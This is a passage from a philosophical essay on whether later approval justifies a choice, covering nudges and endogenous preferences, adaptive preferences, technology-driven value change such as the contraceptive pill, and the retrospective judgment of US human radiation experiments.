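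The town has a good case. The children will have to live with the result, and if they never miss the wood, it is odd to say they suffer from its absence. The objector's own love of woods also has a cause, probably childhood walks, so it is no more neutral than a love of plastic. Keeping the wood also costs money, and the objector wants later generations to pay for his taste. He expects them to thank him because they will have grown up with the wood.

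But the objector can reply that children who grew up beside the wood would be just as glad that the town had kept it, so the town needs some other reason, such as the cost. He can add that people may lack something without missing it, as someone who never learned to read may not miss novels. The fact that people learn to love woods does not make the woods' value a mere matter of taste, just as learning arithmetic does not make arithmetic one. His objection may also not be about human enjoyment at all. The legal scholar Laurence Tribe warned in 1974 that people who defend nature only by appealing to human wants may weaken the sense of obligation that led them to defend it.

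The children's contentment refutes the prediction that they will be miserable without the wood, but not the claims that a wood has more to offer them or that the town owes something to the wood itself. The objector still has to argue for those claims, and his own liking for trees is not enough to support them.

He has another argument that does not depend on whose taste is better. People who inherit the wood can still replace it with plastic, but people who inherit the plastic cannot get back a wood that took 400 years to grow. If the town needs the money for a clinic, though, patients who would die without it have a stronger claim than people who might one day prefer the wood.

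## Approval that the decision itself produced

The town that plants plastic trees helps shape the values of the people who will later judge that decision. Governments do this on a smaller scale when they nudge people with reminders, warnings or default options. In 2008, the economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein proposed that nudges should leave people better off "as judged by themselves". Sunstein's *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves* (2017) compares a good nudge to a GPS device, which may find a better route than the driver would but lets the driver choose the destination. The comparison fails if the nudge can also change what people want.

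### When the test gives no single answer

A nudge often helps people do what they already wanted to do. Luke has heart disease and sometimes forgets his pills, so his doctor texts him reminders. Edna has been meaning to join her university's pension plan, and the university starts enrolling everyone who doesn't opt out. Both are glad of the nudge and would have welcomed it in advance.

Sunstein thinks the test also works for people who struggle with self-control. In his example, Ted wishes he had never started smoking, and he quits when the government puts graphic pictures of sick smokers on cigarette packets. The economist Robert Sugden doubted that many people would admit to such a problem. Sunstein asked about 200 people online whether they had any self-control problem, and 70% said they did. But people can admit to a minor problem, such as eating too many biscuits, without wanting the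 government's help.

The test has no single answer when the nudge itself produced the person's preferences, which are then called endogenous. Mary's health plan is cheap and has limited coverage. It was the default, and she likes it and doesn't want to switch. If the default had been an expensive plan with better coverage, she would have liked that one and kept it. Thomas can't decide whether to have an operation. His doctor recommends it, stressing what he could lose without it, and he agrees. If the doctor had advised against it, stressing what he could lose by having it, he would have agreed too. Both cases resemble a self-confirming choice, except that someone else did much of the choosing.

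A nudge can also reverse a preference that someone already had. Jonathan liked making calls while he drove, until some vivid warnings put him off. He now can't imagine why anyone would do it. Whether the warnings pass the test depends on whether someone asks him before or after they changed his mind.

A government can't avoid the problem by leaving people's preferences alone. Sunstein (1993), in *Endogenous Preferences, Environmental Law*, argued that the law has to give each right to someone before people can bargain over it, and that people often value a right more once they have it. Residents who start with a right to clean air will tend to value it more than they would have if the factory had started with a right to pollute. When policymakers ask how much people want clean air, the answer may therefore depend partly on existing law.

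Sunstein replies that the test still rules out some nudges. In another of his examples, an employer moves the salads to the front of the cafeteria, and Gretchen, who used to enjoy high-calorie lunches, starts eating salad and enjoys it just as much. If she had disliked the salad, the nudge would have failed the test. To choose between outcomes that people would like equally, he suggests measuring their welfare directly or looking at what informed people pick when they have to make an active choice. Measuring welfare seems workable in Mary's case, because researchers could compare the medical debts and untreated illnesses of people on each plan.

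Approval is harder to use as a test when a choice changes a person's whole life. Paul and Sunstein (2025), in *As Judged by Themselves*, apply the test to legal interventions and conclude that it is indeterminate for transformative choices, because people might be happy either way. They think welfare may still settle these cases, despite serious questions about whether such different goods can be compared at all.

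How far this helps depends on what welfare is. If welfare means getting what one wants, the problem returns, because the choice determines what the person wants. Measures such as lifespan or freedom from pain avoid this problem, and they could settle a case where one of the two lives is much shorter. They don't help Ana much, because she would probably be equally healthy in either country.

### Pettigrew's replacement test

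Asking people whether they approve of the nudge both before and after it doesn't solve the problem, as Pettigrew shows with a case he calls Unhappy Parent. Someone without children rates life as a parent at 128 and a child-free life at 120. After adopting, they would rate their life as a parent at only 12 and the child-free alternative at 8. They would approve of a nudge toward adopting at both times, although it would lead them into a life they hardly value.

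Pettigrew therefore keeps both questions but changes what the answers rest on. Instead of using the person's ratings at each moment, he uses the weighted averages of his Aggregate Utility Solution. A nudge is legitimate if it leads to what the person prefers by those averages, both before and after. He contrasts Unhappy Parent with Happy Parent, in which someone mildly prefers to stay child-free but would come to love being a parent. In both cases the person's ratings stay the same if they don't adopt. If the present self gets three quarters of the weight, the averages before the decision are:

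| | Parenthood, rated before | Parenthood, rated after | Parenthood, average | Child-free life, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Happy Parent | 8 | 128 | 38 | 12 |
| Unhappy Parent | 128 | 12 | 99 | 120 |

The new test correctly blocks the nudge in Unhappy Parent. But it allows the nudge in Happy Parent, the case Pettigrew used to discredit the original test. He thought it seemed wrong in that case for a government to nudge someone toward a life they didn't want, knowing that it would change what they wanted. With these numbers, his own test would forbid the nudge only if the present self had more than about 97% of the weight.

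Pettigrew can reply that the weights are the person's own, so the government would only be helping them do what they would choose after considering all their selves. This makes the test very hard to meet, because officials would have to infer the weights from people's statements and past choices, and many people have never settled on any weights. When someone has not, he would allow a nudge only if the government had strong evidence that the person would choose weights that favored the nudge.

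He sets this limit because he worries about the government's power. A state that gives its citizens aims they would not have chosen is doing something like spreading party propaganda in schools, even if the citizens are pleased afterwards. His reason is not that the nudge would violate the person's autonomy. On many accounts, people are autonomous if they endorse their aims on reflection, as the new parent does.

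### Choosing for someone else

Parents shape their children's aims far more than governments do, and this is widely accepted. In *Transforming Others*, Howard (2015) asks when parents can defend a decision by telling a child "you'll be glad I did it". She repeats a story from the journalist A. J. Liebling about an old clown from the Fratellini family, who said on French television that his father, "bless him", had broken his legs when he was a child so that he would walk comically. The father could have predicted his son's gratitude, but it didn't justify breaking his legs.

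Harman asks what a person should do, all things considered. Howard asks only whether a parent may treat a child in a certain way, and the answer can be yes even if another choice would have been better. She sees the appeal of looking to the child's later attitudes, since this makes parents consider what the child will care about and can help when they can't imagine the child's future for themselves. Hearing parents of a deaf baby, for instance, can ask deaf adults how they feel about their own parents' decisions.

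But the justification can easily become circular. The philosopher John Rawls imagined a psychiatrist whose treatment makes a patient replace one philosophical belief with another and then accept both the new belief and the treatment. The psychiatrist can defend the treatment by saying that the patient is glad of it, but he can only explain why she is glad by saying that he treated her. Howard thinks Rawls was too quick to dismiss the patient's acceptance altogether. All values have causes, including the ones children get from their education, and the patient may by now have good reasons of her own.

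Howard proposes that parents consider how the child would feel about every option, not just the one they favor. If the child would reasonably be glad of one and reasonably regret the other, the parents are justified in choosing the first. The clown's father could predict that his son would be glad if he broke his legs, but he had reason to suspect that this gladness would only be a way of coping with having few other options. The son would also be glad if his father left his legs alone, and the father would have no such reason to doubt that gladness. For a deaf baby whose parents are considering a cochlear implant, Howard thinks the child could reasonably be glad of either decision, so the parents have to decide on other grounds.

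The clown's son would have been glad either way, so comparing the options is not enough to condemn his father. Howard can condemn him only because she discounts one of the two attitudes for the way it formed. People can disagree about whether an attitude should be discounted like this. A critic might say that deafness also restricts a child's options and that deaf adults are making the best of it. Howard answers that a mother can reasonably reject this, because many of the obstacles come from how other people treat deaf people. People who disagree about whose gladness counts are therefore partly disagreeing about which lives are restricted.

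### What later approval proves

Later approval can be stronger or weaker evidence that a choice was right, depending on how the approval forms. Suppose, for illustration, that 100 of 200 choices are right and the rest are wrong, by some standard other than later approval. If 90% of people approve after a right choice and 30% after a wrong one, 90 of the 120 approvals follow right choices. Learning that someone approves then raises the probability that they chose rightly from 50% to 75%. If 90% approve either way, 90 of the 180 approvals follow right choices, and the probability stays at 50%.

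| Approve after a right choice | Approve after a wrong choice | Probability that an approved choice was right |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 30% | 75% |
| 90% | 90% | 50% |

People who chose rightly are equally likely to approve in both cases, so we can learn little from a high approval rate unless we know how often people would approve of a mistake. Even if every Fratellini son blessed his father, this would not show that he was right if boys with broken legs nearly always come to approve.

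Disapproval can be informative too. In the first case, 10 people disapprove of right choices and 70 of wrong ones, so the probability that a regretted choice was right is 12.5%. In the second case, that probability is still 50%.

The calculation needs a standard of rightness that doesn't depend on approval. For Mary, the standard might be whether her insurance covers the treatment she turns out to need at a price she can afford. For Ana, the standard is much less clear. Someone who believes that later approval makes a choice right has no use for the calculation, but must accept that the clown's father chose well.

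### Sour grapes

The political theorist Jon Elster discussed preferences like the clown's in his 1983 book *Sour Grapes*. The title comes from the fable of a fox who can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. If a just society is one that satisfies people's wants, keeping the grapes from the fox is no loss to him, since he doesn't want them. Elster asked why people's wants should settle what is just when those wants may come from a process that has already settled the choice.

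He called preferences like the fox's adaptive because they form when people unknowingly adjust to limited options. He did not object to people deliberately changing what they want. A runner who injures her knee, for example, might take up swimming and work at enjoying it. The fox and the runner both end up wanting what they can have, so it is not obvious why only the fox's preference should be suspect.

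In *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, Colburn (2011) argues that Elster never drew this distinction satisfactorily. The difference can't simply be that the fox changed unconsciously, since people rarely decide to want food or sleep either. For Colburn, adaptation depends on covert influence, meaning that the person has to be unaware of what explains the preference. The fox could hardly go on believing that the grapes were sour if he realized that he believed it only because he couldn't reach them. The runner, however, can explain exactly why she took up swimming and still enjoy it as much as before.

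This seems a real improvement, though the old clown is still hard to classify. He knew why he walked as he did, but he may not have known whether he loved clowning for its own sake or because he could do little else.

Even a preference with a bad history may be worth satisfying. Terlazzo (2018), in *Must Adaptive Preferences Be Prudentially Bad for Us?*, argues that the same adaptive preference can be bad for someone from the perspective of one time in their life and unobjectionable from that of another, because experience may have transformed them in between. Suppose a family stops a girl from studying medicine, and she becomes a dressmaker. At seventeen, her growing interest in clothes is what remains of an ambition she had to give up. At fifty, she loves her work, and it would be unkind to treat that love as a symptom. Her family still can't use her love of the work to defend stopping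 her. Whether they were right is a separate question from what is good for her now, and her present preference is much better evidence about what is good for her now.

### Working toward a value

Unlike the dressmaker, who didn't set out to love clothes, some people try to acquire a new value. The philosopher Agnes Callard discusses them in her 2018 book *Aspiration*. One of her examples is a student who takes a music class because she suspects there is something good in classical music that she can't yet hear. The student can't fully explain why the class is worth the effort, because only someone who already loved the music could. Callard thinks the student is still acting rationally, because she has a "proleptic reason", which is based on a value that she grasps only dimly but expects to understand better over time.

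Ullmann-Margalit and Paul focused on the moment when someone decides to change their life. Callard's student changes gradually, by listening and practising, and as she does so she regards her present taste as inadequate compared with the taste she is trying to acquire. Her later self therefore has some authority over her that doesn't depend on her later approval. If Ana wanted to become more independent and moved partly for that reason, her later love of independence would have the same kind of authority. But she currently prefers to stay, and nothing suggests that she has this aim.

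### When must a person endorse their values?

Callard's student endorses the change before it happens. Many theories of autonomy require people to endorse their own preferences on reflection, without specifying when. Pettigrew (2021) takes up that question in *Autonomy for Changing Selves*. If people only need to endorse a preference while they hold it, an addict who is content with his addiction may count as autonomous. If they need to endorse it in advance, a devoted parent who used to want a child-free life does not count as autonomous.

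It is also unclear whether autonomy belongs to a whole person or to each of their successive selves. Someone who installs an app that cuts them off from social media after five minutes takes an option away from a later self who would have used it. If each self has its own autonomy, the app reduces the later self's autonomy, but if autonomy belongs to the whole person, installing the app may be a good example of exercising it.

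These difficulties affect anyone who wants later standards to count only if they formed in the right way. The most plausible conditions are that the person had good information, that nobody manipulated them, that their standards survive reflection, and that they endorsed the change beforehand. Each condition works in only some cases.

Suppose Thomas is glad he had his operation only because he thinks he would have died without it. If most patients who refuse it recover, he is misinformed, and his approval shouldn't count as evidence that his doctor advised him well. But the old clown knew what his father had done, and presumably also that other fathers didn't do it, and he approved anyway.

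To illustrate manipulation, Pettigrew imagines a government that uses subliminal messages and emotional blackmail to make someone adopt a child despite their strong opposition. The new parent loves the child so much that when they learn of the government's methods, they are glad it used them. Because the parent approves even after learning everything, their approval would excuse the government under a condition about information, but not under one about manipulation. The parent's love is still a good guide to how they should live now, as the dressmaker's is. The manipulation condition doesn't help with Mary, though. Her approval is also a product of the decision, but nobody manipulated her, because someone had to decide what would happen to people who made no choice.

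Reflection would probably help the fox, because he only has to ask himself how he knows what the grapes taste like. It might make things worse for a woman in an example by the philosopher Marilyn Friedman, which Colburn discusses. Her upbringing has taught her to want to obey her husband. She doesn't want to wash the dishes, but she wishes she had no such disobedient desires. If she reflects, she may well side with obedience, although her reluctance to wash up is arguably the more independent of the two desires.

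Requiring people to have endorsed the change beforehand works for Joan, a student in one of Sunstein's examples. She already wanted to drink less when her university told her that four out of five students drank no more than twice a month. She cut back and was glad, and her earlier wish is good evidence that the university didn't plant this preference in her. But the conservative heir's cousins would fail the condition, since none of them went to work with the peasants in order to become ashamed of their opinions, even though theirs is one of the more trustworthy changes of mind in these cases. Some people who would meet the condition deserve less trust, such as a cult recruit who spends years trying to feel the devotion that the leader demands.

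None of the four conditions quite captures how the cousins differ from the fox. If the peasants had been as the cousins imagined, working beside them would probably have confirmed the cousins' prejudices. The fox would have called the grapes sour no matter how sweet they were, so his contentment proves nothing, just like the approval of people who are equally likely to approve whether they chose rightly or wrongly. It therefore seems more useful to ask whether someone would have disapproved of a bad choice than to check that their standards have a respectable history.

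This question is easiest to answer when there are facts for the person to discover, as there were about the peasants. When two ways of life suit different tastes, it may be unclear what a bad choice would have been. Ana could still use the question when she talks to emigrants. If they are all glad they went, including those who are lonely and out of work, she has learned that emigrating tends to make people glad they emigrated. She would learn more from a group in which some regretted going and could tell her why.

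## How technologies change the values of a society

Unlike a government that nudges people, those who build or adopt a new technology seldom intend to influence what their society values. They may do so anyway, and later generations then judge the technology by standards that it helped to form. Philosophers call a change in a society's values technology-induced when a new technology is one of the causes.

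### Values as tools

In *Understanding Technology-Induced Value Change* (2022), the philosophers Ibo van de Poel and Olya Kudina explain such changes with ideas from the American pragmatist John Dewey. They describe values as tools for judging situations, tools that people carry over from earlier experiences and share, to some extent, with the rest of their society.

Dewey called a situation indeterminate when people feel that something is wrong but can't yet say what the problem is. Their unease may conflict with the general values they already hold, and this prompts what Dewey called inquiry. They try to identify the problem, treat their existing values as hypotheses about how to deal with it, and test solutions in practice. If the old values don't help, they reinterpret them or develop new ones. On this view, a technology changes values indirectly, by creating situations that people can't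 handle well with the values they have.

Van de Poel and Kudina distinguish three outcomes. In value dynamism, people reinterpret a value for one situation only. For example, Jane and her brother Bob have four slices of bread, and Jane decides it is fair for her to have three because she is much hungrier. In value adaptation, the new interpretation spreads. If enough people keep reaching conclusions like Jane's, their society may come to understand justice as giving to each according to need. In value emergence, existing values are little help, so people develop a new one. People had worried for centuries about exhausting forests and soil, but sustainability became a widely shared value only in the late twentieth century, after industrial damage had spread across the world.

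The right to be forgotten shows the process step by step. The early internet was built on the idea that it was good to remember everything forever. Then this began to hurt people. A teacher could lose her job over an old photograph with alcohol bottles in it, and a man's crime could still be the first thing an employer saw long after he had served his sentence. People felt that something was wrong, asked for the information to be removed, and argued about it in public and in court. In 2014, a ruling by the Court of Justice of the European Union in a case against Google gave Europeans a right to have some of this material taken down.

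Van de Poel and Kudina classify this as adaptation but admit that it could be any of the three. A British law of 1974, for instance, already allowed people not to disclose some old convictions. The classification affects how we should judge the people who built the early internet. If their society already valued letting people outgrow their past, they overlooked something they could have considered, but they are harder to blame if the value was new.

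A weakness of this account is that unease can fade for different reasons. People may have found a better way to live with a technology, or they may just have got used to it and stopped wanting what they couldn't have.

### Six mechanisms

Van de Poel and Kudina concentrate on what people do once a technology has unsettled them. John Danaher and Henrik Skaug Sætra, who also study technology and moral change, list six ways in which a technology can affect moral beliefs and practices in the first place:

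| What the technology changes | Example | Moral effect |
|---|---|---|
| People's options | Ventilators keep a body alive after the brain has stopped working | Doctors have to decide whether they may do this to preserve organs for donation |
| The costs of a choice | Anonymous comments make it safer to insult strangers | The norm of politeness weakens |
| Whom people can have relationships with | Phones and planes connect people who live far apart | People have to work out what they owe to distant strangers |
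| What people expect of each other | Email reaches employees at home | Colleagues criticize those who don't reply promptly |
| Who has power in a relationship | Car buyers can compare prices online | Salespeople bargain more honestly |
| How people see a situation | Ultrasound shows parents an image of the fetus | Some parents come to see it as a patient |

One technology can work in several of these ways at once. A smartphone gives people new options, leads others to expect quick replies and lets citizens film the police. *Conceptual Mediation in Technomoral Change*, a reply to Danaher and Sætra, adds that moral concepts also shape a technology's effects. Ventilators gave doctors a new option, but what doctors thought they could do with it depended partly on the concept of brain death.

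Some of these changes don't fit the Deweyan account well. If insults become easier to make, they can become more common without anyone first feeling uneasy and looking for better values. *Moral Uncertainty in Technomoral Change* (Nickel, Kudina and van de Poel, 2022) makes a related objection to a theory developed by Tsjalling Swierstra, Dirk Stemerding and Marianne Boenink. According to that theory, people normally follow moral routines without thinking about them, and start arguing about those routines when a technology disrupts them. Nickel and colleagues reply that people sometimes replace one routine with another with little argument. People can also argue fiercely about a technology that nobody has used yet, such as a chip for selecting the characteristics of one's children.

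### Different changes in different groups

In *A Pluralistic Model of Technology-Driven Value Change*, Nickel (2025) argues that a society's values can change in several ways. In one, which Nickel calls simple change, the whole society gives up one set of values and adopts another.

In emergent change, people acquire values for a new activity without giving up any they had before. Nickel imagines a teenager in Sacramento in the 1990s who discovers the internet and learns to value playfulness and open access online. His parents don't understand computers, and he has no earlier views about online life to abandon.

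In differential change, groups start with different values and move in different directions. When the contraceptive pill arrived in the United States, Black Americans had only recently, and precariously, regained control over having children after slavery. Nickel argues that for them, the pill belonged to a set of technologies, including forced sterilization, that helped stigmatize Black fertility. The usual story, that people replaced chastity with sexual freedom, leaves out this experience.

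Nickel accepts that researchers still need to test his categories against historical cases. But if he is right, a society may have no single set of later standards, so someone who defends a decision by predicting that people will be glad of it has to specify which people.

### What the pill changed

The pill is probably the most popular example of a technology that changed a society's morals. In *Understanding value change*, Van de Poel (2022) examines the Dutch case, drawing on work by Swierstra and by Evert Ketting.

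When the pill arrived in the Netherlands in about 1963, a conservative sexual morality was still the public norm. Family doctors had been reluctant to prescribe contraceptives because the existing ones often failed, and they feared adding to the number of abortions. The pill was very reliable, so the same concern now gave them a reason to prescribe it, and they could accept it without changing their values.

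Women could also take the pill without drawing attention to their sex lives. Unlike a condom, it wasn't directly connected to having sex, and some women took it for medical reasons. By 1976, 40% of Dutch women were using it. Van de Poel thinks it unlikely that all of them wanted looser sexual morals.

In the decades after the contraceptive pill arrived, people in Western countries came to see sex as largely separate from having children, and became more accepting of homosexuality and of sex outside marriage. Hopster (2022) points out in *Future value change* that chastity lost much of its moral importance. People also came to think of pregnancy as something to plan, which made them less willing to accept an accidental one.

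This last change may explain why the pill had little effect on the Dutch abortion rate. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a group of women used to have 100 unplanned pregnancies a year and ended 10 of them. If the pill reduced unplanned pregnancies to 20 a year, but the women now ended half of those, there would still be 10 abortions.

A doctor who prescribed the pill in 1963 to prevent abortions could still defend that decision in 1980, given what doctors knew when it was made. But the pill hadn't done what the doctor hoped. By 1980, many patients would probably have praised it instead for letting them decide when to have children. They cared more about this partly because the pill had made such planning normal.

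### Did the pill cause the change?

Swierstra called the pill a motor of moral change but warned against overstating its role. Many Dutch people kept their traditional views, and others might have adopted the new ones without it. According to Ketting, people's personal values had begun to shift before the public norm did. Condoms had also existed for centuries without starting a sexual revolution, so making casual sex less risky was evidently not enough to start one.

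Van de Poel therefore thinks that the pill worked together with a slower change between generations. Some people already wanted more freedom than the public norm allowed. The pill made it easier for them to act on that wish, and as more people did so, the norm weakened.

He also discusses an idea that could help explain why the norm had lasted until then. The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri describes groups in which everyone follows a norm they privately reject, because each person believes the others support it. If some Dutch people were in this position in 1963, the pill may have changed their behavior and their beliefs about what their neighbors thought more than it changed their own views. Their later approval of the pill would then be less suspect, because it would rest partly on values they held before they used it.

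The decline in stigma against children born outside marriage is harder to explain. The economist Marina Adshade argues that contraception contributed indirectly. As sex outside marriage became acceptable, some couples used no contraception or found that it failed, and the resulting births made unmarried parenthood seem more normal. But Hopster notes that people in England strongly condemned such births until the early twentieth century. If the stigma began to fade then, the pill can't have started the decline, though it may have sped it up.

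All this makes it plausible that the pill accelerated a change already under way, but it doesn't show how large the effect was. One country's history isn't enough to separate the pill's effect from those of growing wealth, the declining authority of religion and everything else happening at the time. Comparing similar places where women gained access to the pill at different times would be a better test.

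### A simulated society

A general theory of value change is even harder to test than a claim about one technology. In *Modelling Value Change*, De Wildt and van de Poel (2024) took the more modest step of turning the Deweyan account into a computer simulation.

The agents are simulated people who use technologies to meet their society's needs. They choose technologies that are acceptable under the society's values, if any are, and favor those they have often used. Using a technology can cause a moral problem, which may grow worse. The agents notice the problem if their society has a relevant value or if it becomes very severe. They can then make a value more important, either temporarily or permanently, or try to invent a better technology. Values that nobody needs for some time fade away.

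Suppose a society values safety and reliability, and chooses coal over nuclear power. Pollution builds up, but nobody notices because the society doesn't value the environment. Once the pollution is bad enough, the society begins to value sustainability. Coal becomes less acceptable, and someone may develop wind power, which may cause its own problems, such as noise.

The researchers varied six settings, including how open the society was to change and how quickly it forgot its values. Their sampling method required 512 × (2 × 6 + 2) = 7,168 runs. They wanted to know whether the simulation could reproduce four patterns:

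- **Stable values.** Societies that forgot their values quickly tended to notice moral problems only once they were severe.
- **Differences in openness.** Societies that were open to change coped better when their needs suddenly changed. They had fewer unsolved problems that they knew about, but they also created more new ones.
- **Moral revolutions.** Sudden, large changes in values were more common after strong shocks, and when a society had many problems and few values.
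- **Getting stuck.** Some societies went on using a technology that they considered unacceptable. The researchers had expected this to result from value change combined with little innovation, but the simulation didn't confirm it. Societies also got stuck when they innovated a lot.

De Wildt and van de Poel don't present these results as empirical confirmation, because they didn't compare them with data from any real society. The simulation shows only that the account can produce such patterns, and rival theories might produce them too. The researchers also found it hard to tell which results came from Dewey's ideas and which came from the extra assumptions needed to build a working model.

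The first result seems especially close to an assumption. If agents need values to notice problems early, we should expect forgetful societies to notice them late. The agents also all share their society's values, so the simulation can't show groups diverging in the way Nickel describes.

### Imagining future moral disputes

People who can't predict how a technology will change their values can still prepare for several possibilities. To help with this, Swierstra, Boenink and colleagues developed techno-moral scenarios, which are stories about how a technology and a society's morals might change together. *Value Change and Technological Design* (van der Weij, Steinert and colleagues, 2023) describes three steps for writing one: setting out the society's current moral views, imagining the disputes the technology could provoke, and then imagining how those disputes might end.

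Swierstra, Stemerding and Boenink applied their approach to a pill against obesity. A simple scenario might begin with many people regarding weight as partly a matter of self-discipline, as they do now. Once the pill is on sale, insurers might ask why they should pay for illnesses it would have prevented, and some people might refuse to take it. The dispute could end with a right to free treatment, or with people blaming anyone who remains overweight for not taking the pill.

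Scenario writers need a way to rule out far-fetched endings. Hopster suggests including only possibilities supported by some positive evidence, such as a historical precedent or a plausible account of how they could come about. When the scenarios are meant to guide decisions, he would concentrate on realistic possibilities that would be especially harmful.

The reviewers imagined in Hansson's hypothetical retrospection live in the future but keep the chooser's present moral values, whereas the people in a scenario may have different ones. Those people have no authority over the decision, because scenarios are meant to help people today consider whether a technology is desirable. The decision still rests on present values, although imagining the disputes in a scenario may lead people to revise those values. The scenario method begins with a description of society's current morals, and whoever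 writes it may miss groups whose values differ from the majority's.

### Designs that can change

Car designers used to concentrate on protecting the people inside the car and only gradually paid more attention to pedestrians and cyclists. Engineers can also prepare for such changes in values by making technologies easier to alter. Van der Weij and colleagues recommend testing new technologies on a small scale, monitoring how people's values change as they use them, and redesigning the technologies if necessary. They also propose three design strategies.

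An adaptable design lets people change the technology itself, as when users adjust an app's settings. A design that is flexible in use stays the same but can serve different purposes or priorities. For example, a thermostat that people can adjust by hand lets them save more energy if they come to care more about sustainability. A value-robust design should still work acceptably if people rank or interpret the relevant values differently.

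For value robustness, van der Weij and colleagues suggest choosing the design with the best average score across several possible sets of values. They also want the design to remain "good enough" if values change, and these aims can conflict. Suppose a company is choosing between two doorbell cameras, with invented scores out of 10:

| | Today's values | If privacy matters more | If security matters more | Average |
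|---|---|---|---|---|
| Films the whole street | 9 | 2 | 10 | 7 |
| Films only the doorstep | 6 | 7 | 5 | 6 |

The first camera has the better average, but it would be a poor choice if people came to care more about privacy. The second is tolerable under all three sets of values, though excellent under none. Taking a simple average also assumes the three sets deserve equal weight, which raises the same difficulty as Pettigrew's weights for different selves.

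Adjustable designs mainly serve whoever controls the settings. When Google introduced Glass, a pair of glasses with a camera, in 2013, it emphasized the wearer's control over their own data. People nearby objected that they couldn't tell whether the wearer was filming them, and more settings for the wearer would not have reassured them. Van der Weij and colleagues want designers to consider everyone a technology affects, not only its users, and to serve values supported by moral reasons, which may differ from what people want.

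That condition is difficult to build into an adjustable machine. If a town can turn off face recognition in its cameras when residents come to care more about privacy, a later council can turn it back on. Parfit's young socialist made his gift of land hard to undo because he distrusted the values he might later have. Designers who fear that a society's values will get worse have a similar reason to leave some settings out.

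## Whether later moral standards deserve deference

Designers who leave out a setting because they distrust the next generation are treating their own morals as better than that generation's. But when people look at the past, they usually assume that whoever came later sees more clearly. In 1994, President Clinton appointed fourteen people to the Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments, whose task tested this assumption. The Committee was to investigate research that the US government had sponsored between 1944 and 1974 and decide which ethical standards to judge it by. It identified nearly 4,000 experiments, according to its *Executive Summary and Guide to Final Report*.

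In the 1940s and 1950s, doctors commonly used patients as research subjects without telling them. By the time the Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments (ACHRE) reported in 1995, federal regulations required informed consent for most research on people. The Committee had to decide whether it could judge the earlier doctors by present standards or only by those widely accepted at the time. The *ACHRE Report* calls this "the problem of retrospective moral judgment".

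### Judging the plutonium injections

The Committee used three kinds of standard, which it described in excerpts reprinted in the American Academy of Health Physics' *Professional Ethics* (1996):

- the policies that government agencies had at the time
- the rules of professional ethics that were widely accepted at the time
- basic principles so fundamental that they apply to the past as well as the present

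An agency that adopts a policy in effect promises to make reasonable efforts to follow it, and people who take a job there take on part of that obligation. To judge doctors whose agency and profession had no rule on the matter, the Committee relied on six basic principles. People ought not to treat others as mere means, deceive them, or inflict harm or the risk of it. They ought to promote welfare and prevent harm, treat others fairly and with equal respect, and respect their self-determination. Any of these principles can give way to another when they conflict.

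The Committee's best-known case began during the Manhattan Project, the program that built the first atomic bombs. Between 1945 and 1947, researchers injected eighteen hospital patients with plutonium. They wanted to learn what fraction of a dose the body excretes, so that they could later estimate weapons workers' exposure from the plutonium the workers excreted. None of the patients could expect to benefit, and all but one of the Committee's members thought the patients had probably not been told this.

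Much could be said in the researchers' defense. The Advisory Committee accepted that they were concerned about national security and worker safety, and that their results still benefited the nuclear industry. It could not establish that the plutonium had physically harmed anyone. In Chicago, where the doses were highest, the researchers chose dying patients who would not live long enough to develop cancer from the plutonium. A 1946 letter described the injections in California as "not divergent from the normal experimental method in the hospital".

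The Committee still judged the injections unethical, because the researchers had used people as mere means and deceived them without an adequate justification. National security might have required them to hide the substance's name, but not to hide that it was an experiment. They could also have looked for volunteers, since members of the public were writing to the Atomic Energy Commission offering to take part in this kind of research.

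Whether the researchers deserved blame was a separate matter, as Michael Yesley, a lawyer at the Los Alamos laboratory, explains in *“Ethical Harm” and the Plutonium Injection Experiments* (1995). The Committee thought that someone who acted wrongly might have an excuse if they acted out of "culturally induced moral ignorance" that nobody could reasonably have expected them to overcome, or if people only later worked out in detail how a principle applied.

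The Committee blamed officials and investigators for having no policies to protect patients in research that could not benefit them. It blamed them less when the patient might have benefited or the research seemed to carry little or no risk. It also recommended that the government apologize to and compensate the families of the plutonium patients, because officials had kept the injections secret for years to avoid embarrassment and lawsuits.

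The Committee's members never agreed on whether to blame individuals, according to *The Controversy over Retrospective Moral Judgment* (1996) by Allen Buchanan, a philosopher who advised them. One difficult case was Charles Wilson, the Secretary of Defense, who in 1953 approved a policy requiring consent, though there was little sign that anyone had enforced it. Wilson might have neglected his duty, but someone below him could have blocked the policy, and perhaps he deserved credit for having one at all. In *Looking Back and Judging Our Predecessors*, Beauchamp (1996) agrees that people can be responsible for what they did half a century ago, but thinks the Committee concentrated on wrongdoing and somewhat neglected blame.

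### Is moral ignorance an excuse?

Buchanan defends judging the researchers in *Judging the Past* (1996). According to a student's class notes on the article, in *Human Experimentation* (Gurung 2003), he argues that people have human rights simply because they are human. People who hear that soldiers in Bosnia killed their prisoners call it wrong without asking whether the soldiers' culture approved. Buchanan thinks distance in time makes no more difference than distance in culture. He accepts that ignorance of the facts can excuse people, but the Committee had found no factual mistake behind the experiments. He also thinks officials behave more responsibly if they know that someone will judge them later.

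The main objection is that the doctors may have known the facts without knowing that what they did was wrong. The philosopher Gideon Rosen argues that people are blameless for acting wrongly if they did not believe the act was wrong and were not at fault in how they formed their beliefs. Harman (2011), in *Does Moral Ignorance Exculpate?*, disagrees. She accepts that someone who spoons cyanide into another person's coffee, thinking it is sugar, may be blameless. But she holds that many people who act wrongly are to blame even though they sincerely believe they are doing nothing wrong. If Rosen is right, a young doctor who had absorbed the customs of his hospital may have been blameless, and the Committee could condemn what he did but not blame him.

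Rosen's excuse fits the young doctor better than the officials. In 1947, the Atomic Energy Commission required consent for future research while keeping the earlier injections secret, partly because it feared the public's reaction. Since the officials expected people to object, they had at least a reason to ask whether the objection was a good one.

The verdict on the plutonium injections rests on the principles against deceiving people and using them as mere means. A doctor in 1945 would already have known that deceiving a patient requires an excuse. The verdict does not depend on the principle of respecting self-determination, which the Committee treated as timeless but which may really have been a principle of 1995. Jay Katz, a member of the Committee, thought that the medical profession of the time knew nothing of a patient's right to autonomy. If Katz was right, perhaps not every conscientious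 doctor accepted that principle.

The Committee therefore held the researchers to principles that they already had or should have had, and did not give a moral view extra weight for being held by later people. Harman similarly holds that the fourteen-year-old should have waited to have a child, whatever she cared about at the time.

### Responding to a revolution that has not happened yet

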